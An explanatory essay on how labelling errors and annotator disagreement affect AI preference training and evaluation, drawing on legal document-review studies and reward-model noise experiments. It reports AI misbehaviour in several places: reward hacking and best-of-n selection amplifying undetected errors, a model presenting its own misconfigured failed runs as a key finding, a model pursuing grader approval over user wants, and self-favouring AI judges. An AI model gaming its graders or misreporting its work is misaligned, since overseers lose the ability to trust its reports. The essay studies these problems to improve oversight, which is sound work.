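If they agree 73% of the time, each is wrong about 16% of the time. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

| Agreement | Kappa | Error per labeller | Labels needed, compared with error-free labels | Error after a majority vote of three |
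|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.30 | 23% | 3.3 times | 13% |
| 71% | 0.42 | 18% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 16% | 2.2 times | 7% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 11% | 1.7 times | 4% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 5% | 1.3 times | 1% |

If error-free labellers would prefer a new model's answers 55% of the time, the model's lead over an even split is five points, and about 400 labels would make that lead twice its standard error. If 16% of the labels are wrong, the lead shrinks to 3.4 points, and the developer needs about 870 labels for the same confidence. In general, an error rate of *e* multiplies the lead by 1 − 2*e*. When the lead is small, the number of labels therefore has to be multiplied by 1 / (1 − 2*e*)², which equals 1 divided by kappa if the two answers are equally common.

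A developer with a budget for three labels could put them all on one pair of answers or spread them over three pairs. When the signal is weak and 16% of labels are wrong, spreading them provides nearly twice as much information. This favours single labels for training, as long as there are plenty of pairs to label. A benchmark's answer key needs repeated labels because each answer in it has to be right. The developer also needs repeated labels on at least a sample of pairs to measure agreement.

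Some training methods correct for random errors directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model. Let *L* be the usual training penalty for a label, *L*′ the penalty if the label were reversed, and *ε* the share of labels that are wrong. The corrected penalty is

[(1 − *ε*)*L* − *εL*′] / (1 − 2*ε*)

With 16% errors, this is about 1.24*L* − 0.24*L*′. When this is averaged over right and wrong labels, the reversed terms cancel and leave the penalty that correct labels would have given. The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information, so the developer still needs more labels. At 50% errors, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The guide says error rates between 5% and 20% cover most real labelling.

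### Three ways to get 73% agreement

These calculations assume that every pair is equally hard and that labellers make mistakes independently, but neither assumption is likely to be true. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of wrong labels in public preference datasets ranges from very small to nearly 50%, and notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts.

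The same 73% agreement could arise in very different ways:

| What the labellers do | Error per labeller | Majority of three | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make independent errors on 16% of all pairs | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Toss a coin on 54% of pairs and are always right on the rest | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| All make the same mistake on 10% of pairs and err independently on the rest | 27% | 18% | 10% |

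Extra votes solve the problem only in the first row. A bigger group won't help if labellers have no idea which answer is better, and if they all make the same mistake, the majority vote will be wrong too. An agreement rate alone can't show which row is closest to the truth.

*JudgmentBench* shows both the benefit and the limits of pooling lawyers' votes. Individual lawyers chose the intended better answer only 67% of the time, but the rankings based on all their votes for each task had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. However, the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones, and lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. Assuming that being longer helps a strong answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' preference for the better answers was associated with length.

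Longer answers may sometimes be better, since careful legal work covers more exceptions. But if the lawyers were using length as a shortcut to judge quality, asking more lawyers wouldn't have revealed it.

### Training on deliberately wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested the effect of random errors by adding them to a public dataset, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Reward models were then trained on the altered data, and the average gap between their scores for the two answers was measured. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved this gap for DeBERTa, a small model, while the larger Gemma-2-2B needed 33% for the same drop. These swaps were in addition to any mistakes already in the dataset.

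*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a gentler decline. Its reward model scored 84% on a standard benchmark after training on the original labels, 80% with 25% random noise and 76% with 50%. When all the labels were random, it scored 53%, about the same as guessing.

The two experiments define noise differently, which explains some of the contrast. Swapping half of all labels leaves nothing useful, but replacing half with random labels leaves roughly three-quarters of them correct, because about half of the replacements are right by chance.

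A third experiment used 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% were wrong. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that results followed the same general trend as with clean labels, though less tightly, and suggests that more comparisons are needed to average out the errors. If the errors had affected all pairs equally, about nine times as many labels would be needed, according to the weak-signal formula. But the researchers generated the errors with the same kind of formula that connects reward scores to labellers' choices, so most fell on pairs with nearly equal scores, where picking the slightly worse answer does little harm.

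A model can become more accurate than the people who trained it. In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report that the best spam filters made fewer errors than the user feedback and outside judgments used to train them. Thousands of messages resemble each other, so a filter can learn the general pattern and ignore occasional wrong labels. The same labels are much worse for testing, because a filter is marked wrong when it correctly contradicts a wrong label.

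### When someone other than the authority trains the model

Randomly swapped labels imitate real disagreement poorly, because a person's mistakes usually have a pattern. Webber and Pickens (2013), in *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, studied what happens when one person labels the training documents but another has the final say on relevance. They scored the resulting software against the second person's judgments.

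The software was significantly worse at sorting documents into relevant and irrelevant when someone other than the authority trained it. Its ranking of documents suffered less, but someone reading down the ranking still had to read 25% more documents, on average, to find the same number of relevant ones.

Sorting suffered more than ranking, perhaps partly because sorting depends on a threshold. A program that sorts documents learns from its trainer how much evidence is enough, while one that ranks them only has to put the stronger candidates first.

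*On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction* (Marcheggiani and Sebastiani, 2015) shows how a program learns its trainer's threshold for marking text. The study used mammography reports in which two equally expert radiologists had marked passages on nine subjects, such as follow-up treatment. The radiologists had first marked 20 other reports together to align their understanding. Their kappa on the 119 reports they both marked was 0.74, but the less strict radiologist marked about a third more text overall.

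The researchers trained a program on one radiologist's version of these 119 reports, then tested it on other reports that one of the two had marked:

| Whose judgment counts in the test | F1 when the same radiologist trained the program | F1 when the other radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| The strict radiologist | 78.3% | 76.5% |
| The inclusive radiologist | 80.8% | 73.3% |

A program trained on the inclusive radiologist's labels and tested against the strict one's marked too many passages, but its higher recall made up for most of the lost precision. With the roles reversed, the program missed many passages and gained almost no precision. A second learning program showed the same pattern, losing 3.4 points in the first case and 8.4 in the second.

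Marcheggiani and Sebastiani define the authority as whoever labels the test data, so the same training labels go from good to bad when the other radiologist takes that role. Neither radiologist was wrong in an absolute sense. For AI feedback, this means that hiring experienced labellers won't be enough if their standard differs from the developer's.

Scholtes (2013) reports in *The Impact of Incorrect Training Sets and Rolling Collections on Technology-Assisted Review* that training samples can contain a great many errors before the results become unacceptable. That fits the simulations in which poor feedback hardly affected Cormack and Grossman's program.

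William Webber's explanation, as Losey recounts it, helps to reconcile these findings. A trainer's mistakes may not matter much if the documents wrongly marked as relevant use similar words to the ones that really are. Webber suggested three situations in which mistakes would do serious harm, though he called them somewhat speculative:

- The relevant documents use special terms that the trainer doesn't recognise.
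- The trainer has a consistently wrong idea of relevance.
- The trainer rejects so many relevant documents that their typical vocabulary no longer looks like a sign of relevance.

In the first two, the trainer's errors are all in the same direction. The third can happen even if the errors are random, as long as there are enough of them.

### Errors that labellers share

Labellers can share an error without talking to each other, because the way a developer presents the work can shift everyone's threshold. In a laboratory study, *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack placed the same documents in different sets for people to review. People called these documents relevant 54% of the time when the rest of the set was random or consisted of documents the software was unsure about, but only 42% of the time when the software had filled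 the set with likely relevant documents.

Something similar could happen when labellers rate a model's answers one at a time. As the model improves, an average answer may start to look poor beside the others, and labellers may mark it down. Labellers who see the same batch would shift in the same direction, so their agreement might not fall. Asking them to compare two answers reduces this problem because they don't need an absolute standard.

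Some consistent errors are harmless, but errors that change which answer the labeller prefers can harm the model. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, which covers labels that express how strong a preference is, found that systematic calibration errors made almost no difference to the reward model's scores. This is probably because a labeller who always exaggerates how much better an answer is can still pick the right one.

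A reward model trained on meaningless labels may learn to favour longer answers. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 after the researchers swapped half of them. The labels no longer gave any reason to prefer one answer over another, so the model relied on a superficial feature.

Training methods can offer some protection against wrong labels. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested a method on labels swapped at random and on labels swapped to favor shorter answers. The method did better than earlier noise-resistant ones on both. But the researchers knew the length preference was false because they had created it. In ordinary training, a developer can't tell from the labels alone whether people prefer short answers because they are clearer or because they are quicker to read.

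The next stage of training makes shared errors worse because the language model changes its answers to get higher scores, whereas a company's old emails stay the same when a reviewer misreads them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits errors in the reward model to raise its score without improving its answers.

Generating many answers and keeping the best-scoring one can make a rare error common. Suppose 2% of a model's answers contain a confident but false legal citation, which labellers consistently mistake for a sign of good research. If the developer generates 50 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, at least one of the 50 will contain a false citation 64% of the time. If the reward model has learned the labellers' mistake, that answer may well be the one kept. Labels that are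 correct for 98% of random answers could therefore produce a model that is wrong most of the time.

Training also selects for high-scoring answers, but gradually, by making them more likely. Random labelling errors have less effect in training because they don't consistently reward any one kind of answer.

### Should a model keep the disagreement?

Many researchers object to treating disagreement simply as a defect in the labels. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Aroyo and Welty, who argued in 2015 that labelling projects wrongly assume every item has a single true answer. Disagreement can also show that the material is ambiguous, the guidelines are incomplete or people differ.

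Imagine that 70% of people want blunt feedback on their writing and 30% want gentle feedback. A majority vote would record only that blunt is better. If the developer trains the reward model on every individual vote, the gap between the scores for blunt and gentle feedback settles near ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, which preserves the 70–30 split. But a single score can't show whether everyone mildly prefers bluntness or two groups want opposite things. When the language model is then trained to get high scores, it may give everyone blunt feedback.

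Developers can keep more of this information in several ways. They can train a model to predict the share of people who would choose each answer. They can also have it predict each labeller's or group's answer separately, then decide afterwards whose views should count. In tests, they can score an answer by the share of people who would accept it. If the public is split 60–40 on a question, the best possible score for a single answer is 60%.

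Keeping both sets of labels may help even when the task has a definite answer. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani describe a 2008 biomedical study by Haddow and Alex, in which a program trained on two people's separate labels was more accurate than one trained on either person's labels alone or on a reconciled version. For medical benchmarks, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that the full set of labels would show whether a model was plainly wrong or agreed with a minority of physicians.

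The opposing view is that much of this supposed difference of opinion is ordinary error. Grossman and Cormack concluded this about the overturned legal codes, and general search experiments provide some support. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) asked crowd workers to explain their relevance judgments. Many of the workers' disagreements with TREC's expert assessors seemed valid. In many cases the expert had made the mistake, so keeping the expert's answer as a separate point of view would have preserved an error.

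The HealthBench data also count against the idea that disagreement mainly reflects hard questions. A separate group of physicians had classified the prompts by what made them uncertain:

| Type of prompt | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how much physicians disagreed. They may agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even if they would treat the patient differently. When a prompt leaves out important details, each physician may make a different assumption about them. Fuller prompts should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

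General strictness, which varied widely among the seven legal review teams, explained even less of the variation in the HealthBench physicians' answers. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of that variation, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians cut the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A developer who asked the physicians to be more or less lenient would probably see little improvement in agreement.

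82% of the variation in the physicians' answers remained unexplained. The physicians may have held different considered opinions about particular cases, or they might have answered differently on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate these possibilities because no physician graded the same case twice. They point to a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reread borderline cases repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. When pathologists are this inconsistent, disagreement between two of them is weak evidence that they hold different views.

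Showing labellers the same pairs again weeks later would help separate inconsistency from settled disagreement. Suppose two labellers agree with each other on 73% of pairs, and each repeats their own answer on 90% of pairs. If they differed only because of random slips, they would also agree with each other on 90% of pairs. Since they agree on only 73%, their settled answers must differ on about 21% of pairs. If each labeller repeated only 73% of their own answers, random slips could explain all the disagreement.

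Even persistent disagreement can come from a misread rule. Before a developer treats a minority answer as evidence of different values, someone has to ask the labeller for a reason and check it against the instructions.

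## Which checks would carry over to AI feedback, and which would not?

Asking a labeller for a reason helps only if somebody has the authority to judge that reason. In a legal review, a senior lawyer does this. Research on legal review suggests several other checks that AI developers could adopt. These checks should work best when a question has a definite answer that somebody can find. They are weaker when nobody has the right to decide, when a model has learned what its judges like, or when the judges can't follow the work.

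### Deciding what counts as correct

The trial with seven review teams ended without a winner because the client didn't trust anyone's coding as the standard. An AI developer can avoid this by naming one person for each task, before labelling starts, whose judgment sets the standard, such as a pharmacist for questions about doses. This person should write down and date each ruling, because TREC's authorities said their view of relevance became more precise as they saw more documents. If a later ruling changes a rule, the developer can then find the labels made before the change.

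The authority should also judge a calibration set, a collection of items for training and testing reviewers. A random sample makes a poor calibration set if the answer that matters is rare. Suppose 10% of items break a rule and a candidate spots 70% of those. A random set of 100 items would include about ten violations, so the candidate's measured recall could easily be anywhere from 40% to 90%. With 50 violations, the range would narrow to about 58% to 82%. Reviewers should also practise on a normal mix, since Roegiest and Cormack found that people accept fewer documents when a set contains many relevant ones.

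Barnett and Godjevac recommend telling reviewers about their mistakes promptly throughout a review. They argue that each team settles on its own threshold for "responsive" and that a single training session can't prevent this. Their trial didn't test this advice, and they doubt that any affordable amount of checking would make the thresholds identical.

A third answer, "arguable", lets reviewers pass a hard item to the authority instead of guessing. It's more useful for routing items than as a final label, since Grossman and Cormack, who designed the category, rarely agreed on which documents belonged in it. Developers shouldn't simply drop arguable items from a benchmark, because the benchmark then wouldn't measure how the model behaves in grey areas.

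The authority needs testing too. Barnett and Godjevac cite a 2006 study by Resnik and colleagues in which people who assign billing codes to radiology notes agreed with each other 47% of the time and with their own earlier codes only 64% of the time. If an authority is that inconsistent, even the best reviewers can't reliably match its answers.

An authority's threshold can also drift. When Virginia's archivist, Roger Christman, made a third judgment on the emails where his first two answers differed, he leaned towards "no". Cormack and Grossman suggest that he may have been more diligent by then, or better informed after seeing so many borderline emails. Mixing disputed items with ones that everybody agreed on would make drift easier to detect and keep the authority from knowing which items were in dispute.

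Cormack and Grossman leave open whether people should see earlier answers when they judge an item again. The answer probably depends on the purpose. A retest of consistency has to be blind, but an authority settling a hard case may do better after reading both reviewers' reasons, without knowing who gave them.

### Checking the labels

People who see an existing label tend to accept it. Barnett and Godjevac quote a warning from Resnik and colleagues that a reviewer is more likely to approve a choice than to make the same choice independently. So labels will seem better than they are if a supervisor checks them by looking them over. The supervisor can avoid this by giving a second reviewer a sample of the same items without the labels.

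The developer should then report error rates separately for each kind of item. Oehrle, in *Retrospective and Prospective Statistical Sampling in Legal Discovery*, gives an example in which lawyers check a sample of 800 documents that a review has already sorted:

| | Review: responsive | Review: not responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: responsive | 80 | 40 |
| Lawyers: not responsive | 40 | 640 |

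The 40 missed documents are 5% of the sample but a third of the responsive documents in it. In a collection of 800,000, the review would have missed about 40,000 responsive documents. Barnett and Godjevac note that somebody usually rechecks documents wrongly marked responsive, while those wrongly rejected go unnoticed unless someone samples the rejects. A harmful AI answer that a labeller has passed as safe could go unnoticed in the same way.

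Separate error rates also show which way reviewers lean. In one collection that Kutlu and colleagues studied, crowd workers agreed with the experts on 76% of the documents the experts called relevant, but on only 63% of the others. The workers may have said "relevant" when they were unsure, which the overall figure of 70% does not show. These figures come from weighting each worker's votes by estimated reliability, which raised agreement with the experts from 65% to 70%. In the other collection, where the workers were more alike, weighting added only one percentage point.

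Oehrle, who worked for a company that offered document review services, also suggests why lawyers avoid such samples. A firm that wanted to find 90% of the responsive documents and learns it found 75% has to either certify a review it knows is poor or pay for more work. An AI developer with a release date has a similar reason not to check its labels. It should decide in advance what error rate would require relabeling.

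According to Cormack and Grossman, getting a second opinion on every label, and a third wherever the first two differ, adds (1 + *d*) × *N* judgments, where *N* is the number of items and *d* is the share in dispute. Checking a random sample takes far fewer judgments, but it mainly measures errors and removes very few. To remove errors without rechecking every label, software can pick out the labels that look wrong and send only those for a second look, as in the simulation with Christman's emails.

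### A budget for 10,000 labels

Suppose a developer wants an answer key with 10,000 yes-or-no labels. Two reviewers label every item, each gets 10% of them wrong, and an authority correctly settles every disagreement. The number of wrong labels left at the end depends on how often the reviewers make the same mistakes:

| | Independent errors | Half of each reviewer's errors in common |
|---|---|---|
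| Both reviewers right | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| Reviewers disagree | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Both reviewers wrong | 100 | 500 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 90% |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |
| Errors in a random audit of 500 agreed items | About 6 | About 28 |

The authority never sees the labels that both reviewers got wrong, so 100 errors remain in the first case and 500 in the second. A manager who looked only at agreement rates would still prefer the second pair of reviewers, who also leave the authority fewer disputes to settle.

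A developer can check whether labelers' errors are independent by auditing 500 randomly chosen items on which the labelers agreed. If the errors are independent, fewer than one such audit in 100 would find 15 or more wrong labels. The audit would add little to the cost of the more than 20,000 judgments the developer has already paid for.

Items that reviewers agree on need auditing as well as the disputed ones, since a document can look clear-cut because every reviewer misreads it the same way. Barnett and Godjevac suggest leaving clear-cut documents to software and giving people the ambiguous ones, which could miss these shared errors.

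Real authorities make mistakes too. An authority who wrongly rejects 2% of correct labels would add about ten false alarms to the six real errors, so the estimated error rate would be about 3% instead of 1%. Oehrle observes that a sample contains few enough conflicts for lawyers to examine each one, and that a closer look sometimes favours the original answer.

An audit that finds 28 errors leaves about 470 others in the answer key. If most of the 28 have the same cause, such as a rule that both reviewers misread, the developer can search for similar items and correct them. If the errors have nothing in common, the developer may have to pay for a third reviewer, preferably one with a different background.

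Random audits are much weaker when the important errors are rare. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, and each reviewer misses 30% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Each reviewer is still right about 98% of the time. If they miss dangerous answers independently, both will pass 18 of them as safe, and a random audit of 500 answers that both passed would include about one. If they miss the same ones, both will pass 60, and the audit would include about three. Finding two would be unsurprising in either case. The developer would need to check the answers that software ranks as most likely to be dangerous, and still use a random sample to estimate how many remain.

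### When nobody has the right to decide

In a lawsuit, one lawyer can define what is relevant, at least until the other side objects. An AI company can likewise appoint someone to decide what its own rules mean. But nobody has a comparable right to decide how blunt a model should be with a grieving user, or how it should discuss a disputed political question. The company still has to choose how its model will behave. If it settles labellers' disagreements about these questions with a ruling, though, the labels will record the company's preference, and the ruling won't show that the minority was wrong.

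Some of the checks still help with such questions. Retests show whether labellers' views are stable, and a few items with obvious answers show whether they are reading carefully. Double review also helps, but it measures how much they disagree rather than how many mistakes they make.

### Models adapt to their judges

A model trained on labels changes towards whatever its judges reward, whereas the documents in a lawsuit don't change in response to review. The closest parallel at TREC was a team that spent hours learning what the authority wanted and could then appeal the codes that hurt its score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it's what one would expect if graders'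 scores had shaped the model.

Because of this, an audit goes out of date. Suppose reviewers tend to overlook one kind of mistake that appears in 0.2% of a model's answers. An audit of 500 answers has a 37% chance of including no examples of it. If the mistake earns high scores, training could make it more common, perhaps raising it to 5% of answers. A new audit of the same size would then include about 25 examples, but the old audit's results wouldn't show the increase.

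Developers should therefore repeat the audit on each new version's output. They should also keep the auditors' answers out of training, or the model may learn to satisfy the auditors as well.

### When the work is hard to check

A contract reviewer working at the usual 50 documents an hour could audit 500 documents in ten hours. Auditing 500 of the GDPval comparisons would take over 500 hours, because each one takes more than an hour.

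Even an expert with plenty of time can miss a mistake that isn't visible in the finished work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own regular tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Somebody who read only the write-up might well have believed it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round of tests in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so people would still need to check their work.

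AI can help people check this kind of work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that tested whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. The human raters came from an online recruitment site that hadn't screened them for skill at fact-checking.

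| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Several people, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging the 280 sentences on which it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. People could therefore improve the result even though the AI was more accurate overall.

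Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Search results and quoted evidence helped them when the AI was right and didn't mislead them when it was wrong. As the raters gained practice, though, even the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people making judgments with help from an AI that was usually right, also concludes that useful assistance is hard to design.

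The DeepMind method has the same weakness as the agreed items in the answer key. Nobody checked the 1,638 sentences on which the AI rater was more confident. The published figures imply that it was wrong on about 125 of them, about three-quarters of the errors left in the best version.

Jain and colleagues could measure accuracy only because more careful human raters had already supplied the correct answers. Their experiment shows that assistance can bring ordinary raters closer to those answers, but not that the same assistance would work on a question that no person could answer reliably.

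Specialists can sometimes help judge an answer that none of them could fully check alone. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each specialist only whether a particular option is wrong, and tests the idea on medical and financial questions. Such judgments can measure a model's accuracy. If each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, a model that is wrong on 30% of questions will choose the ruled-out option on about 10% of them. Multiplying that share by three gives the model's error rate.

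In this example, the developer would need about four times as many questions to get the same precision as with a full answer key. The method also assumes that one of the options is right, so it wouldn't suit an open-ended research report.

### Models as second reviewers

A model could be a cheap second reviewer, but it may be biased when it judges its own work. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models screening job applications preferred résumés they had generated to ones written by people, even when the researchers controlled for content quality. The measured bias ranged from 68% to 88%. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

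GDPval's automated grader used OpenAI's GPT-5. According to *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, the grader's judgments matched the experts' less closely when it assessed capable OpenAI models. If so, a developer that grades its own models this way will get the least reliable results for its best ones.

However, a preference for AI writing isn't always a bias. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) describes a test of feedback on draft papers. GPT-5.5 favoured feedback from Claude, another company's model, over reports by paid experts, and former journal editors also favoured the AI feedback. Without the editors' opinions, it would have been hard to tell whether GPT-5.5's preference reflected better feedback or just a familiar style.

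Models can also be consistent without being accurate. 张 (2026), in *AI与人*, reports on a study led by the University of Cambridge in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 undergraduate papers from three British universities. Even with full marking criteria, the models matched the human markers' degree class only 35% to 65% of the time, although they gave almost the same mark when they marked the same paper again. Their marks clustered towards the middle, and they gave higher marks to papers that were longer or had a wider vocabulary or more complex sentences. Two human markers would also disagree on some papers, so not every mismatch was a model error.

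The Cambridge-led team recommends using models only as a "second pair of eyes", for example to flag papers where the model's mark is far from the human's. Because the models' marks clustered in the middle, this check would tend to flag the best and worst papers even when the human marker was right.

A developer can make shared mistakes and favouritism less likely by using a grader from a different company and hiding who wrote each answer. But models from different companies can share habits, as all three did in the marking study, so people still need to audit the items where the grader and the first reviewer agree.

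### The arguments for and against transfer

Few of the legal findings depend on the law, which is the best reason to expect them to transfer. A high accuracy figure can hide missed items in any field where the important items are rare. Radiology coders contradicted themselves, as Christman did, and people in the DeepMind experiment relied too much on a verdict they could see, much as Resnik and colleagues' warning would suggest.

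The checks can also show when the comparison with legal review does not hold. If a task has no stable answer, the authority will probably answer differently when retested on the same items. If two reviewers share a blind spot, an audit of the items they agreed on may reveal it. For short items, a developer could test for both problems with a few hundred extra judgments.

The legal studies measured how closely reviewers and software matched a person's reading of documents, and no training had shaped those documents to please that person. This is the best reason to doubt that the checks would carry over to AI feedback. Training a model favours answers that get high scores, so it can concentrate the model's mistakes where the labellers, the authority and the auditors all miss them. Every check would then give a good result, and the developer might trust the model more than if nobody had checked.

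This limits what a clean audit can prove. The checks are still worth running, since a developer who can't get reliable labels for easy questions is unlikely to get them for hard ones. But for hard output, developers also need tests that don't depend on the judges' opinions, such as running the code, repeating the experiment or planting known errors.

If experts put 100 subtle flaws into otherwise good reports and the judges find 60, the judges are missing about 40% of such flaws, however well they agree with one another. They may miss even more of a model's own mistakes, because training can favour the ones that judges don't notice.
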